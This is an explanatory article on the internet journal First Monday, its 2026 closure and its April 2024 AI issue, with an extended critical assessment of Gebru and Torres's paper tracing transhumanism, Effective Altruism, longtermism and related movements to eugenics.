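# First Monday, the internet studies journal, and its paper "The TESCREAL bundle"

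## First Monday and its April 2024 issue on AI

First Monday was a free, peer-reviewed journal about the internet, published online every month from May 1996 until May 2026. Its best-known work on AI is "The TESCREAL bundle: Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence", an April 2024 paper by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a proposed AI system that could do most or all of the intellectual tasks people can do. It has no agreed exact definition. OpenAI's charter, for instance, defines it as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, which leaves out much of what people use their minds for. TESCREAL is Gebru and Torres's acronym for seven movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, (modern) cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism.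 They argue that these movements descend from eugenics, the project of improving human populations by controlling who has children, that the seven belong together as one bundle, and that the race to build AGI grew out of this bundle and does harm. Both had presented much of this argument in talks and essays in 2023, so some critics responded before the paper was published.

### How the journal worked

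Edward Valauskas, an American librarian, proposed the journal to the Danish scientific publisher Munksgaard in the summer of 1995, according to First Monday's *About the Journal*. Munksgaard agreed that September. Valauskas became chief editor, with Esther Dyson as consulting editor and Rishab Aiyer Ghosh as international editor. They planned to start in January 1996 but had too few good papers by then. The first issue came out on 6 May 1996 at a World Wide Web conference in Paris, on diskettes as well as online. It was Munksgaard's first peer-reviewed electronic journal, as Times Higher Education reported that week.

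The journal was named for its planned publication schedule. Frantsvåg (2026), in *Reflections on the demise of First Monday*, finds an earlier parallel in 1664, when the council of the Royal Society ordered the printing of its *Philosophical Transactions* on the first Monday of every month. Jan Erik Frantsvåg is a librarian at UiT The Arctic University of Norway who published in the journal and has written the most useful account of its end.

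In *Editors' Introduction*, Valauskas, Dyson and Ghosh (1996) wrote that the internet had plenty of good material and plenty that was "arrogant, foolish and stupid". They wanted a place where someone read and edited material before it was published. They also promised critical analysis, including coverage of the internet's politics and regulation, so an issue on the power of the AI industry was well within the journal's original scope.

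Munksgaard decided to sell the journal in 1998, and its three editors bought it that December. They moved the server from Copenhagen to the University of Illinois at Chicago, where the library provided the machine and technical support.

First Monday never charged authors or carried advertisements, and authors kept the rights to their work. The journal also says it never charged for subscriptions, which is true, although in the first year readers had to register for a password and Munksgaard suggested an optional payment of 100 Danish kroner. From 1997 everything was open to everyone. Librarians call journals that are free to read and free to publish in "diamond" open access.

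*First Monday* used double-blind review, so authors and reviewers did not know each other's names, according to the University of Illinois Library's guide for prospective authors. Reviewers looked for originality and timeliness and usually took 30 to 60 days. Accepted papers went into the next available monthly issue, which is quick by academic standards.

By April 2024 the journal had published 2,317 papers by 3,427 authors in 335 issues. The final count, in May 2026, was 2,482 papers in 360 issues. Frantsvåg counts 367 issues. The difference probably comes from special issues, since 360 is almost exactly one issue a month for thirty years. The library guide gives an older count of 1,381 papers in 218 issues, which was taken from the journal's site in 2017 and was probably already out of date, since 218 monthly issues only reach the middle of 2014.

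First Monday rejected about 85% of submissions in 2011 and published 74 articles. By Frantsvåg's calculation, its unpaid editors handled about 490 manuscripts that year. The journal had no income and no bank account. Around 2010, Norway's national journal ranking, which is used to allocate money to universities, placed First Monday in the higher of its two tiers.

The Directory of Open Access Journals, the main register of such journals, dropped First Monday in June 2017, giving its standard explanation that the journal did not adhere to best practice. That explanation can cover anything from a missing form to a serious failing, and Frantsvåg could not find out which it was. The journal does not seem to have reapplied. Its removal affected European authors because many research funders in Europe follow Plan S, an open-access policy that requires journals to be listed in the directory.

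### The closure

On 6 January 2026 First Monday announced that its May issue would be its last. Michael Zimmer of Marquette University shared the news on the Association of Internet Researchers' mailing list a month later, on 6 February, and people began offering help the next day. Kruse (2026), in *First Monday shutting down after 30 years*, wanted to save the journal partly because undergraduates could find full-text research there without a paywall. Zimmer and another list member, An Nguyen, had each published their first academic paper in it. In a short post, *First Monday @ 30*, the Canadian education writer Stephen Downes (2026) called it the journal that other journals should have aspired to be.

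Skains (2026), in *First Monday - Online session to discuss saving it?*, offered to host a video meeting and pointed out that even a volunteer team would have to pay for hosting and web management. Jacob Groshek then used the thread to invite people to a new journal with AI-assisted reviewing and a planned author fee of $475. Dom Ford of the University of Bergen replied that it was inappropriate to promote this in a discussion about First Monday, which had always refused to charge authors.

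The volunteers did not take over the journal, and it published its last issue in May 2026, thirty years after its first. The University of Illinois at Chicago and the Library of Congress hold the back issues. The journal also took part in LOCKSS, a system in which many libraries each keep their own copy of a title. OEGlobal's *Monday Connect* (2026), a post on the forum of an open education association, found no sign that the archive would go offline.

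The reason it closed is less clear. Groshek told the list that he did not know. A professor in Rotterdam, who had been through the closure of another journal, suggested first asking the editors for their reasons and what alternatives they had rejected. Frantsvåg, who admits to not being an insider, blames a lack of institutional money and compares the journal to a cow in an old joke, which dies as its owner gradually stops feeding it. In Frantsvåg's account, the university supplied some software and hosting, but a journal that size mainly needs labor, which academics provided in what little spare time they had. Universities reward people for writing papers, but hardly at all for editing or reviewing them.

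This is a plausible guess. Handling hundreds of manuscripts a year without pay for thirty years is reason enough to stop. There is no evidence that the AI issue or the reaction to it played any part.

### The special issue

First Monday's April 2024 issue was "Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power". It went online on 14 April, according to the journal's home page for the issue. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf edited it. Both were connected with Data & Society, a New York research institute that studies the social effects of technology.

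A few weeks later, Hendrix (2024) interviewed the two editors and two of the contributors, including Torres, in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Burrell said the issue began after a conference rejected one of Burrell's papers, though it had received some useful reviews. Burrell knew of other work on power in AI that was "floating around" without a publisher and asked colleagues for more. They sent a pile of papers, and First Monday agreed to publish them together.

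The peer review was also unusual. Metcalf told Hendrix that the editors asked authors for the reviews they had already received elsewhere, then tried to design what Metcalf called a supportive peer review. Burrell said the contributors reviewed each other's papers. Neither mentioned whether outside referees also read the papers under the journal's normal double-blind rules. People often cite Gebru and Torres's "The TESCREAL bundle" as peer-reviewed, and it was, but at least some of the reviewers were fellow contributors to an issue with a declared point of view. Such reviewers can do a lot to improve an argument, but they are less likely to tell the author that its premise is wrong. Metcalf, for one, had no doubts about the premise, and said of the movements' vision of the future that "it's so wrong, it's not even worth saying it's wrong."

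The issue contains an introduction and seven papers. dblp, an index of computer science publications, lists them all on its page *First Monday, Volume 29*. One, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, studies the AI safety field. Another is about content moderation during the Sheikh Jarrah crisis, and a third is about undersea cables in Africa.

The paper on participatory AI, by Meg Young, Metcalf and five others, is about the conflict between participation and scale. Social scientists have good methods for finding out what a community needs from a technology, but these methods are slow and work locally. The makers of large language models want one system that serves everybody. Metcalf told Hendrix that the paper describes this conflict but offers no solution.

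Abeba Birhane, Jelle van Dijk and Frank Pasquale argued against robot rights on metaphysical, ethical and legal grounds. They say machines are not the kind of thing that can have rights or be denied them. They would rather the debate turned to limits on machines that hurt people.

Burrell's own paper treats automated decisions as a form of domination. Burrell thinks the loss of self-determination is a more basic problem than the unfair distribution of loans or jobs, which is what researchers who worry about algorithms usually focus on. Even a perfectly fair system can stop people from deciding for themselves. Burrell's suggested remedies include consulting the people affected and banning automation in some cases.

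### Gebru and Torres

Gebru became known for her work in AI ethics. In 2018, she and Joy Buolamwini showed that commercial software for guessing gender from a photograph made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. She later co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In late 2020, her managers told her to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it, and her employment ended within days. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. A year later she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) to do AI research independently of the big technology companies.

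Torres told Hendrix that they had spent ten years inside the movements the paper attacks, and that much of their work in that time was on AI safety, the field that tries to prevent advanced AI from causing a disaster. They were a longtermist, someone who holds that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Torres also coined the acronym TESCREAL. By 2024 they had a postdoctoral post at Case Western Reserve University and had become one of the movements' harshest critics, describing the movements' vision of the future to Hendrix as a kind of tyranny. Torres therefore knows the literature better than most critics do, though people who leave a movement are not usually its most charitable readers.

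### Why the paper appeared in First Monday

The issue's editors, Burrell and Metcalf (2024), offer an explanation for why work like this struggles to find a publisher. In *Introduction for the special issue of "Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power"*, they argue that the power, wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists appear to constrain what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. On their view, deciding how people talk about the AI industry is a form of power that computer scientists cannot name in their own journals. They want the field to face this, along with what they call the "troubled history" of the ideas behind the pursuit of AGI, which is plainly a reference to Gebru and Torres.

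Their evidence is mostly the old reviews. Metcalf told Hendrix that in many of these, reviewers said something like "don't name power", or complained that a paper was too negative about the research community or generalised too much about people. Metcalf thought this was unfair to papers based on historical and sociological evidence.

The claim is probably partly true. Gebru's exit from Google is a very clear case of a company pressuring a researcher over a paper. But the case is also evidence against the claim, because at least one computing venue was willing to publish the paper, which severely criticized the industry's main product. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" appeared in March 2021 at the Association for Computing Machinery's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, and it became one of the most famous papers in the field.

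The way the editors gathered their papers also limits what the reviews can prove. Burrell looked for papers about power that had not found a publisher, so naturally their reviews included complaints about how they handled power. The collection left out papers that named power and were accepted at the first attempt, so it can't show how common those are. Metcalf told Hendrix about pressure from "community norms", meaning researchers who dislike seeing their colleagues attacked. That is a real obstacle for a critic, but it is quite different from industrialists controlling the journals with their money.

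Neither the editors nor Torres told Hendrix that anyone had rejected "The TESCREAL bundle", so it may or may not have been one of the papers that struggled to find a venue. A history of seven intellectual movements would be an odd submission to most computer science conferences, whatever its politics. First Monday covers the internet and society, has a broad readership and charges no fees, so it was a natural place for the paper regardless of any industry influence on computer science publishing. The simplest explanation is that Burrell and Metcalf were putting together an issue on this subject and First Monday agreed to publish it.

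One complaint that Metcalf listed, that a paper generalises too much about people, deserves a bit more respect than it got. A reviewer who makes it may be protecting friends, but may also be right. Gebru and Torres generalise about seven movements and the thousands of people in them, so a hostile referee would have raised this objection first. Their fellow contributors were not the most likely people to press it.

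## The claim that seven movements descend from eugenics

Gebru and Torres begin by asking, "What ideologies are driving the race to attempt to build AGI?" According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they looked for an answer in the writings of leading figures in the race, investigative reporting on projects and money, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism.

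*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from Gebru's institute, DAIR, says that because of the movements' descent from eugenics, racism, ableism and similar attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that these attitudes lead to AI systems that harm marginalized groups.

"The TESCREAL bundle" makes three claims about eugenics, and each needs its own kind of evidence. Showing that the movements share ancestors requires memberships, letters and citations that connect one generation to the next. Showing that discriminatory attitudes continue requires knowing how common they are, and whether they are more common than among other academics and programmers. A collection of ugly quotations isn't enough, since any large group will supply some. Showing that the attitudes shape AI systems requires tracing a belief to a decision about how to build a system. Gebru and Torres have plenty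 of evidence of shared ancestry, some evidence of continuing attitudes, and very little that connects those attitudes to AI systems.

### The seven movements

Torres defined all seven movements in a public conversation with Gebru in July 2023, nine months before the paper came out. The news site Truthdig published the transcript as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. The writer Ozy Brennan gave more neutral definitions in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024), a critical essay about Torres's earlier articles, not the First Monday paper. The list below draws on both sets of definitions and takes most of its dates from Globaia's online digest of the paper.

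- Transhumanism is the belief that people should use technology to radically improve human bodies and minds, for instance by living indefinitely or gaining new senses. The biologist Julian Huxley popularized the word in 1957, and the modern movement took shape in the late 1980s.
- Extropianism was the first organized form of transhumanism, with a strong libertarian streak. Max More and Tom Morrow started it in 1988. "Extropy" was meant as the opposite of entropy: ever more intelligence, order and vitality.
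- Singularitarianism is the belief that AI will learn to improve itself and then leave human intelligence far behind, an event its followers call the singularity. The word dates from 1991, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the idea famous with a 2005 bestseller.
- Modern cosmism looks forward to posthuman minds that spread through space and re-engineer the universe itself. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel set it out in *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010. Brennan considers it nearly a synonym for Extropianism.
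- Rationalism here means the community around the website LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its members try to reason and make decisions better, and many of them have concluded that AI is the problem that matters most.
- Effective Altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill set up its first organization in 2009, according to the magazine New Humanist.
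- Longtermism, the concern for the far future that Torres once shared, got its name in 2017. MacAskill and Ord are its best-known advocates, though the philosopher Nick Bostrom had worked out much of it years earlier.

### From Galton to longtermism

Francis Galton, a cousin of Charles Darwin, founded the eugenics movement. "Positive" eugenics encouraged people with desirable traits to have more children, while "negative" eugenics stopped the supposedly unfit from having any. Governments used force to do this, and California forcibly sterilized some 20,000 people between 1909 and 1979. Gebru and Torres call both kinds the first wave of eugenics. Its methods worked over many generations, if they worked at all.

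Gebru and Torres date a second wave of eugenics from the 1990s, when genetic engineering and other biotechnology made it possible, at least in theory, to improve people within a single generation. Torres said in 2023 that the main difference between the waves is the method. They present the TESCREAL movements as the prime example of the second wave.

Huxley connects the two waves. He kept promoting eugenics after the Second World War and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, according to an article on transhumanism's history in the online magazine Seen & Unseen. In 1950 he wrote that humanity would be "consciously fulfilling its real destiny" once enough people believed in transhumanism. First-wave eugenicists wanted to perfect the human stock, but Huxley wanted the species to go beyond itself. Torres considers this step the birth of transhumanism and described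 it to Tribune, in *The curious sci-fi beliefs of the AI tech elite* (2025), as "eugenics on steroids".

None of this is in serious doubt. Huxley's views on eugenics were also not unusual for his time. *The Bare Replacement*, an archival study of geneticists and bioethicists, found that many of them kept defending eugenic practices long after 1945. Torres acknowledges that the rise of Nazism persuaded Huxley that eugenicists should reject racism.

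The link from Huxley to the Extropians is looser. Thirty years separate them, and More does not credit Huxley, according to Seen & Unseen. Transhumanists usually name other influences. Bostrom and the sociologist James Hughes, for example, trace the movement to humanism and the Enlightenment, as the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology notes. These accounts are weak evidence, since people tend to choose flattering origins, and Bostrom's own history of the movement does quote Huxley. Still, sharing a word and a broad ambition with someone is a weaker link than having learned from them. In a later encyclopedia entry, *TESCREAL*, Torres traces the movement to nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism as well as to eugenics.

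From the Extropians onward, the connections between the movements are much easier to trace because many of the same people were involved. The Extropian mailing list had only about 100 members, according to Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?*, and they included More, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky later founded the Singularity Institute and then LessWrong. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. His 2002 paper made existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future prospects, a subject of study. Goertzel also took part in the Extropian movement and co-edited the first book on AGI.

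Gebru told the 2023 audience that she had expected the connection between eugenics and AGI to be subtle and roundabout. Then she read Goertzel, whose stated aim was a "transhuman AGI" that would succeed humanity, and concluded that the link was direct.

Effective Altruism fits the claim of descent badly. It began with Ord, who made headlines by pledging £1 million of future earnings to charity, and MacAskill, who joined because he liked the idea of using evidence to choose charities. Torres describes it as what happens when Rationalists turn from improving their reasoning to improving their morals, but that is not how it started. Transhumanism influenced it through later contact, not descent. Bostrom's institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years, and in *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, Ord wrote that humanity's full flourishing would probably involve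 becoming something beyond today's humans.

The New Zealand writer Danyl McLauchlan discussed TESCREAL on the radio in July 2024, in RNZ's *Silicon Valley's cult of tech utopianism*. According to Wikipedia's article *TESCREAL*, his main objection is that some people in these groups do want to engineer superhumans, but effective altruists generally want to help the poor and are astounded to be accused of being part of a malevolent eugenics conspiracy.

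Gebru answered this kind of point in 2023 by saying that the eugenicists also wanted to do the most good possible. She is right that good intentions prove little. But people who run soup kitchens want that too, so the comparison can't show that effective altruists resemble eugenicists in particular. It is hard to see what resemblance is left when a person's main project is buying malaria nets for poor families in Africa, since eugenicists wanted fewer children from people they looked down on and the nets keep such children alive.

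### Race, IQ and the evidence that old attitudes persist

Most of the evidence about attitudes appeared in Torres's January 2023 essay, *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*. The essay centers on an email that Bostrom sent to the Extropian list in 1996, when he was a 23-year-old graduate student. Bostrom wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people, said he liked that blunt phrasing, and used a racial slur to illustrate how outsiders would hear it. His larger point was that people outside the list might react badly to such provocative bluntness.

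Torres found the email in 2022 and contacted people who had been in the thread. Bostrom heard about this and published an apology in January 2023, before Torres could publish anything. He repudiated the email and called the slur repulsive, but he declined to say whether genes contribute to differences in intelligence between groups, saying that this was not his area and that he would leave it to people who knew more. Torres reads this as a sign that Bostrom still believes what he wrote. The apology doesn't establish that, but Bostrom had an obvious opportunity to say that the racist claim he was apologizing for was false, and he didn't.

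Another member of the list wrote of wanting the white and black races to live apart. In 1997 a student group, the MIT Extropians, told new students in a pamphlet that women and "underrepresented" minorities at the university were on average less intelligent and ambitious than their classmates. Torres acknowledges that some members of the list objected to the call for separation and to Bostrom's email.

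Torres also points to the phrase "dysgenic pressures" in Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks. Dysgenic is the opposite of eugenic, and eugenicists used the word constantly. Bostrom worried that intellectually talented people were having fewer children in some places, so humanity might slowly evolve to be more fertile and less clever. Torres sees a racial subtext, since white people had lower fertility than other groups at the time, but does not mention that Bostrom went on to say that IQ scores had been rising and that evolution was so slow that other developments would make the issue moot. So although Bostrom put it on the same list as nuclear war and hostile superintelligence, he did not present it as a pressing danger.

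Still, it was an odd thing to include, and Bostrom came back to it in a 2017 chapter. He and his colleague Anders Sandberg wrote that IQ and fertility were negatively correlated in many modern societies. They cited three papers from the 1970s and 1980s, one of which compared the test scores and family sizes of white and nonwhite Americans. Rebecca Sear and Cathryn Townsend, who study population and anthropology, object to this way of thinking. Their paper *'Dysgenic fertility' is an ideological, not a scientific, concept* criticizes a study of Norwegian men for using it as a framework.

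One of Torres's weaker examples of eugenic thinking is a 2019 tweet in which Yudkowsky said that IQs in Norway seemed to be falling. He added that the drop showed up within families, so immigration and "dysgenic reproduction" could not be the cause. The tweet shows that Yudkowsky knew the theory of dysgenic reproduction, but he was rejecting it as an explanation for the drop.

The evidence about Charles Murray is mixed in the same way. Murray co-wrote *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book notorious for its treatment of race and intelligence. Sandberg and the philosopher Julian Savulescu used the book's data on IQ and poverty in a book chapter. Scott Alexander, probably the most widely read Rationalist writer, has publicly sided with Murray. In a leaked email, Alexander also called "human biodiversity", the theory that groups differ in intelligence for genetic reasons, "probably partially correct".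 This is real evidence about an influential person. But Torres also counts it against longtermists that they appeared on the podcast of Sam Harris, who had defended Murray, and that MacAskill accepted a blurb from Harris for a book, a standard that would implicate a great many authors.

Gebru and Torres also quote Carla Zoe Cremer, a former effective altruist who revealed in 2023 that the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested a measure for scoring people called PELTIV, short for "potential expected long-term instrumental value". Cremer wrote that candidates could earn points only for an IQ above 120, and that one with an IQ of 100 would lose points. People working on poverty or climate change got low scores, and those working on AI got the highest. This is one of the paper's better pieces of evidence because it involves an institution and not just one person's old email. But Cremer was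 describing a trial, so we can't tell from this account whether the Centre ever chose anyone this way.

PELTIV also shows a problem with the category. Wanting clever recruits may be snobbish, but universities and banks want them too. Geneticists commonly believe that genes explain some of the difference in test scores between individuals, which is different from the racist claim Bostrom made in 1996, that genes make one race less intelligent than another. Gebru and Torres treat the movements' "obsession with IQ" as a legacy of eugenics, and eugenicists did help to develop IQ tests. But much of the material shows only that people care a lot about intelligence, which is not evidence that they hold the racist belief.

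The bigger difficulty is how Torres collected the examples. They told the 2023 audience that the January essay was "just kind of cataloging some of the more egregious and shocking instances." Those instances show that such attitudes exist among prominent members, but not that the attitudes are "pervasive", as the paper calls them. Torres says that not every effective altruist or longtermist shares them, and that the problem is how many respected people express, promote or tolerate them. A survey comparing members with similar people outside the movements would be far better evidence, but neither the essay nor the paper seems to offer one.

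### Origins and voluntary enhancement

Even if all seven movements did descend from eugenics, it would not follow that anything is wrong with them today, because where an idea came from does not settle whether it is true or good. Philosophers call this mistake the genetic fallacy. For example, Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also gave statistics the idea of correlation, which statisticians still use.

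Demography is a closer comparison. In *Demography and the rise, apparent fall, and resurgence of eugenics*, Sear (2021) describes how the field was heavily involved in eugenics in the early twentieth century and largely rejected it in the decades after the Second World War. Sear worries that eugenic ideas are returning to academic life and suggests ways to resist them. She can do this as a demographer because a discipline can break with a terrible past.

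Gebru and Torres reply that the TESCREAL movements never broke with eugenics. This is fair, but it means the history alone gives their case little support. The case depends on the evidence about present attitudes, which has gaps.

Transhumanists say they did break with the old eugenics. The World Transhumanist Association's FAQ, mostly written by Bostrom, condemned the coercion in twentieth-century eugenics and rejected its racial and class assumptions. The philosophical defense of this position is called "liberal eugenics", the title of a 2004 book by Nicholas Agar. On this view, the old eugenics was monstrous because states decided who could have children and hurt people who did not fit. If parents choose for themselves whether to screen an embryo for disease, or even for intelligence, the state forces nobody and no one loses the right to have a family. Defenders see this as a difference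 in kind and would ask critics to identify a victim.

Torres accepts that transhumanism is a form of liberal eugenics but thinks it would be illiberal in practice. In the January 2023 essay they predicted that carrying out the longtermist program would make societies more uniform, restrict freedom and worsen inequality. This could plausibly happen through social pressure. If most parents at a school had selected embryos for high intelligence, the others would feel strong pressure to do the same, even if the law left the choice to them. Torres also points out that Savulescu, a prominent defender of enhancement, once argued for compulsory "moral bioenhancement", the use of biotechnology to improve people's morals.

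Disability scholars have an objection that does not depend on coercion. Biopolitical Philosophy's *Transhumanism is Eugenics for Educated White Liberals* (2023) argues that the meaning of "intellectual disability" has always shifted. John Locke used the term "idiot" for Indigenous people and the poor, and such labels helped determine who counted as a full citizen. Even in a free market for embryos, someone would have to decide which traits are defects, and that decision might reflect the same prejudices.

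Several companies now sell embryo screening for IQ, appearance and educational attainment directly to customers, according to a University of Oxford report on an article by early-career researchers. The researchers say the tests have known problems with validity.

Any account that treats the enormous difference between forced sterilization and a parent's choice as a detail of method misses what made eugenics a crime. But consent does not settle who decides which people are better. On that question the critics have a point, at least against transhumanists who want to select for intelligence. Their criticism is much weaker against people who want to cure aging, or effective altruists who have no interest in enhancement. Brennan notes that effective altruists quite commonly worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism.

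### From attitudes to AI systems

The last claim, that eugenic attitudes shape the AI systems people build, has the least support. Gebru and Torres make it hard to test by conceding that many people working on AGI do not hold TESCREAL views, and may not know how close they are to them, while maintaining that the ideologies drive the race anyway. That could be true, since founders and funders can set a direction that thousands of employees follow for ordinary reasons like salary and curiosity. But then the evidence has to come from the decisions of those founders and funders. A memo showing that a lab's leaders chose a training method because of their views on intelligence would be excellent evidence, far better than a racist email from 1996 by someone who did not build the systems.

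Biased AI systems also have a simpler explanation, which Gebru helped to establish. The face-analysis products that she and Buolamwini tested in 2018 were narrow commercial tools, not attempts at AGI, and building them didn't require transhumanist beliefs. To explain the errors on darker-skinned women, Buolamwini and Gebru pointed to the standard collections of face photographs, which consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people. Language models learn from internet text, which contains plenty of racism, so they would pick up some of it even if their makers knew nothing about eugenics or transhumanism.

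The ideologies could also matter by persuading people to try to build a single system that does everything. But that effect would come from the movements' ambitions for AI, which someone could share without holding any of the prejudices Torres catalogs.

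## Whether the seven movements form one bundle

Shared ancestry alone would not make the seven movements one bundle today, but Gebru and Torres also group them on other grounds. According to Jaiswal's summary of the paper, the movements share many members, and their followers expect the future to bring either utopia or doom and have great influence in the technology industry.

The acronym began as a way to save space. In the 2023 conversation that Truthdig published, Torres said the draft had become unmanageable because they and Gebru had to list several movements every time they introduced someone. Torres gave the example of Bostrom, whom they connected to all seven. Gebru's explanation was that "they all go to the same conferences".

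### Members and money

Torres's June 2023 Truthdig essay, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, compares the movements to suburbs that have sprawled into each other until no clear borders remain. This makes membership hard to pin down. The essay first defines a "TESCREAList" as someone who endorses most or all of the seven ideologies, and later as anyone linked to more than one. A doctor who gives to malaria charities as an effective altruist and also accepts longtermism would meet only the second definition.

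Torres calls Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism "just variations of transhumanism", so it is unsurprising that the same people appear in all four. It is harder to show that transhumanists belong with Rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists. Gebru conceded in 2023 that people in the last three movements did not have to be transhumanists, though she thought all seven shared a wish to maximize some measure of good. Torres agreed that utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, had been hugely influential, but added that a person could be a transhumanist, an effective altruist or a longtermist without being a utilitarian. There is therefore no obvious belief that every member has to hold.

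The case for a bundle therefore depends mostly on people and money, where it is much stronger. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, the online digest of the paper, lists the main payments. The investor Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis secured Thiel's investment in the company at Thiel's mansion after the institute's 2010 conference. Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn were also early backers of DeepMind. In 2015 Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others pledged $1 billion to start OpenAI. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in Effective Altruism, added $30 million two years later. Former OpenAI executives founded Anthropic and raised $704 million within a year, including $500 million from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who later went to prison for fraud.

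This is good evidence of a small circle whose members kept funding each other's projects. In the interview with Hendrix, Torres drew from this the bold conclusion that without these ideologies, we would almost certainly not be talking about AGI today. Torres also said that the profit motive was half of the explanation for the leading AI companies, or perhaps less.

That seems plausible for the founding of the companies, but less so for their growth. The paper says the movements' billionaires have contributed tens of billions of dollars to the bundle. The sums in Globaia's list total about $1.5 billion, and most of that was a pledge. Microsoft alone reportedly put $10 billion into OpenAI in 2023, and Torres accepts that Microsoft did it to make money. In any case, influence would be a reason to care about a bundle, but it doesn't show that there is one, since several separate movements could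 be influential too.

### Paradise or extinction

Gebru and Torres call the AGI utopia and the AGI apocalypse "two sides of the same coin". David Pearce, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom, wanted to abolish suffering and spread "paradise engineering" through the universe. Altman has predicted unlimited intelligence and energy before the end of the decade. Bostrom wrote that doom would be the "default outcome" of an AGI with the wrong goals, but he still thought people should build one with the right goals.

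Musk held both positions within a few months. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asking AI labs to pause for six months, and that July he announced his own AI company, xAI. Gebru wrongly told the 2023 audience that he announced it "the next day". She thinks Musk has been consistent, because he warns of an apocalypse whenever somebody else controls the leading company.

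Torres sees a religion in the bundle, with a heaven that people build themselves, a resurrection for those who freeze their bodies, and a machine that will be either God or a demon. Brennan answers that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and that there is nothing sinister about doing so.

The comparison with religion fits Kurzweil or Goertzel. But in the 1950s people also said atomic energy would end either scarcity or civilization, without needing a common creed. Anyone who thinks a technology will be extremely powerful is likely to imagine both very good and very bad results. The shared expectation may only show that these people all believe AGI is possible.

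### The AI safety community

In another paper in the special issue, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined part of this network, the AI safety community. They asked how it develops and keeps itself going, treating it as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They traced the origins of three of its ideas (effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety) and analyzed four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions.

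They concluded that several overlapping communities had merged into one, and that its recruiting and its research supported each other. They illustrated this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a university club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models, and spends the evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums. Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund strengthened the network with large grants in 2022. The fund dissolved when his company went bankrupt that year, but the community carried on. Ahmed told Hendrix that some of the money let computer science professors skip a semester's teaching, and that the professors thought of it as just another grant.

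The study supports the overlap between Effective Altruism, longtermism and work on existential risk, but it was not about Extropians or cosmists. Its method is better suited to showing how a community holds together than to measuring how many members hold particular beliefs. Ahmed kept meeting people in Effective Altruism merchandise who said they didn't agree with all the ideas but really liked the community. Such people would add to any count of overlapping members without sharing the worldview.

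### How the term spread

Torres introduced the acronym publicly in a Twitter thread in March 2023, over a year before the paper came out. Dave Troy soon used it in *Understanding TESCREAL*, published in The Washington Spectator, which linked it to Silicon Valley's turn to the political right. By the time Torres published the Truthdig essay on 15 June, the Financial Times, Business Insider and VentureBeat had all used or examined the term.

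Marc Andreessen, a billionaire venture capitalist who wants AI development to go faster, described himself as a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile for a while. He may have been teasing his critics. Even if he meant it, he adopted the label only a few months after its invention, so his use of it is weak evidence that the seven movements already formed one bundle.

Brennan's 2024 essay mentions endorsements of the concept in Scientific American and the Financial Times. In July 2025 the British socialist magazine Tribune interviewed Torres about it at length. Torres wrote the entry *TESCREAL* for Oxford University Press, which dates the movement to the early 1990s and its great influence in Silicon Valley to about 2015. The entry suggests that academic publishers take the term seriously, but it is not an independent assessment, because Torres coined the term.

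The term's meaning has become looser. The Nation's *Silicon Valley’s Quest to Build God and Control Humanity*, which spells the acronym "TESCERAL", describes the seven philosophies as promising wonders as long as nobody obstructs the already powerful. That is a fair description of Andreessen's politics but a bad one of Yudkowsky's, since he wants governments to stop what the industry's most powerful companies are doing.

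### Critics of the label

Brennan, who writes from inside the effective altruist and Rationalist communities, thinks the label describes a real worldview that many people in Silicon Valley share but hardly notice, and that outsiders who don't know this worldview find their arguments baffling. Brennan compares this to explaining American politics to a medieval peasant, who would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in voting and free speech. "Liberal democracy" would be a useful name for what the two parties share.

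Brennan objects that Torres infers shared conclusions from shared premises, and writes as if everyone who accepts one of the ideologies accepts the rest. Torres can fairly reply that the June 2023 essay describes a range of positions and says that not every TESCREAList holds the most radical views. But the essay also calls the whole bundle a serious threat, largely because of what Bostrom, Yudkowsky and a few others have written, and it would be strange to judge a whole movement by its most extreme members.

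James Hughes and Eli Sennesh criticized the bundle more harshly in a 2023 essay, *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, calling it a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible beliefs. The paper was not out yet, so they were responding to Gebru and Torres's public statements. They were still arguing against the acronym on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* in 2025. Hughes has a stake in the dispute because he runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which he founded with Bostrom, and has spent decades arguing for a left-wing transhumanism.

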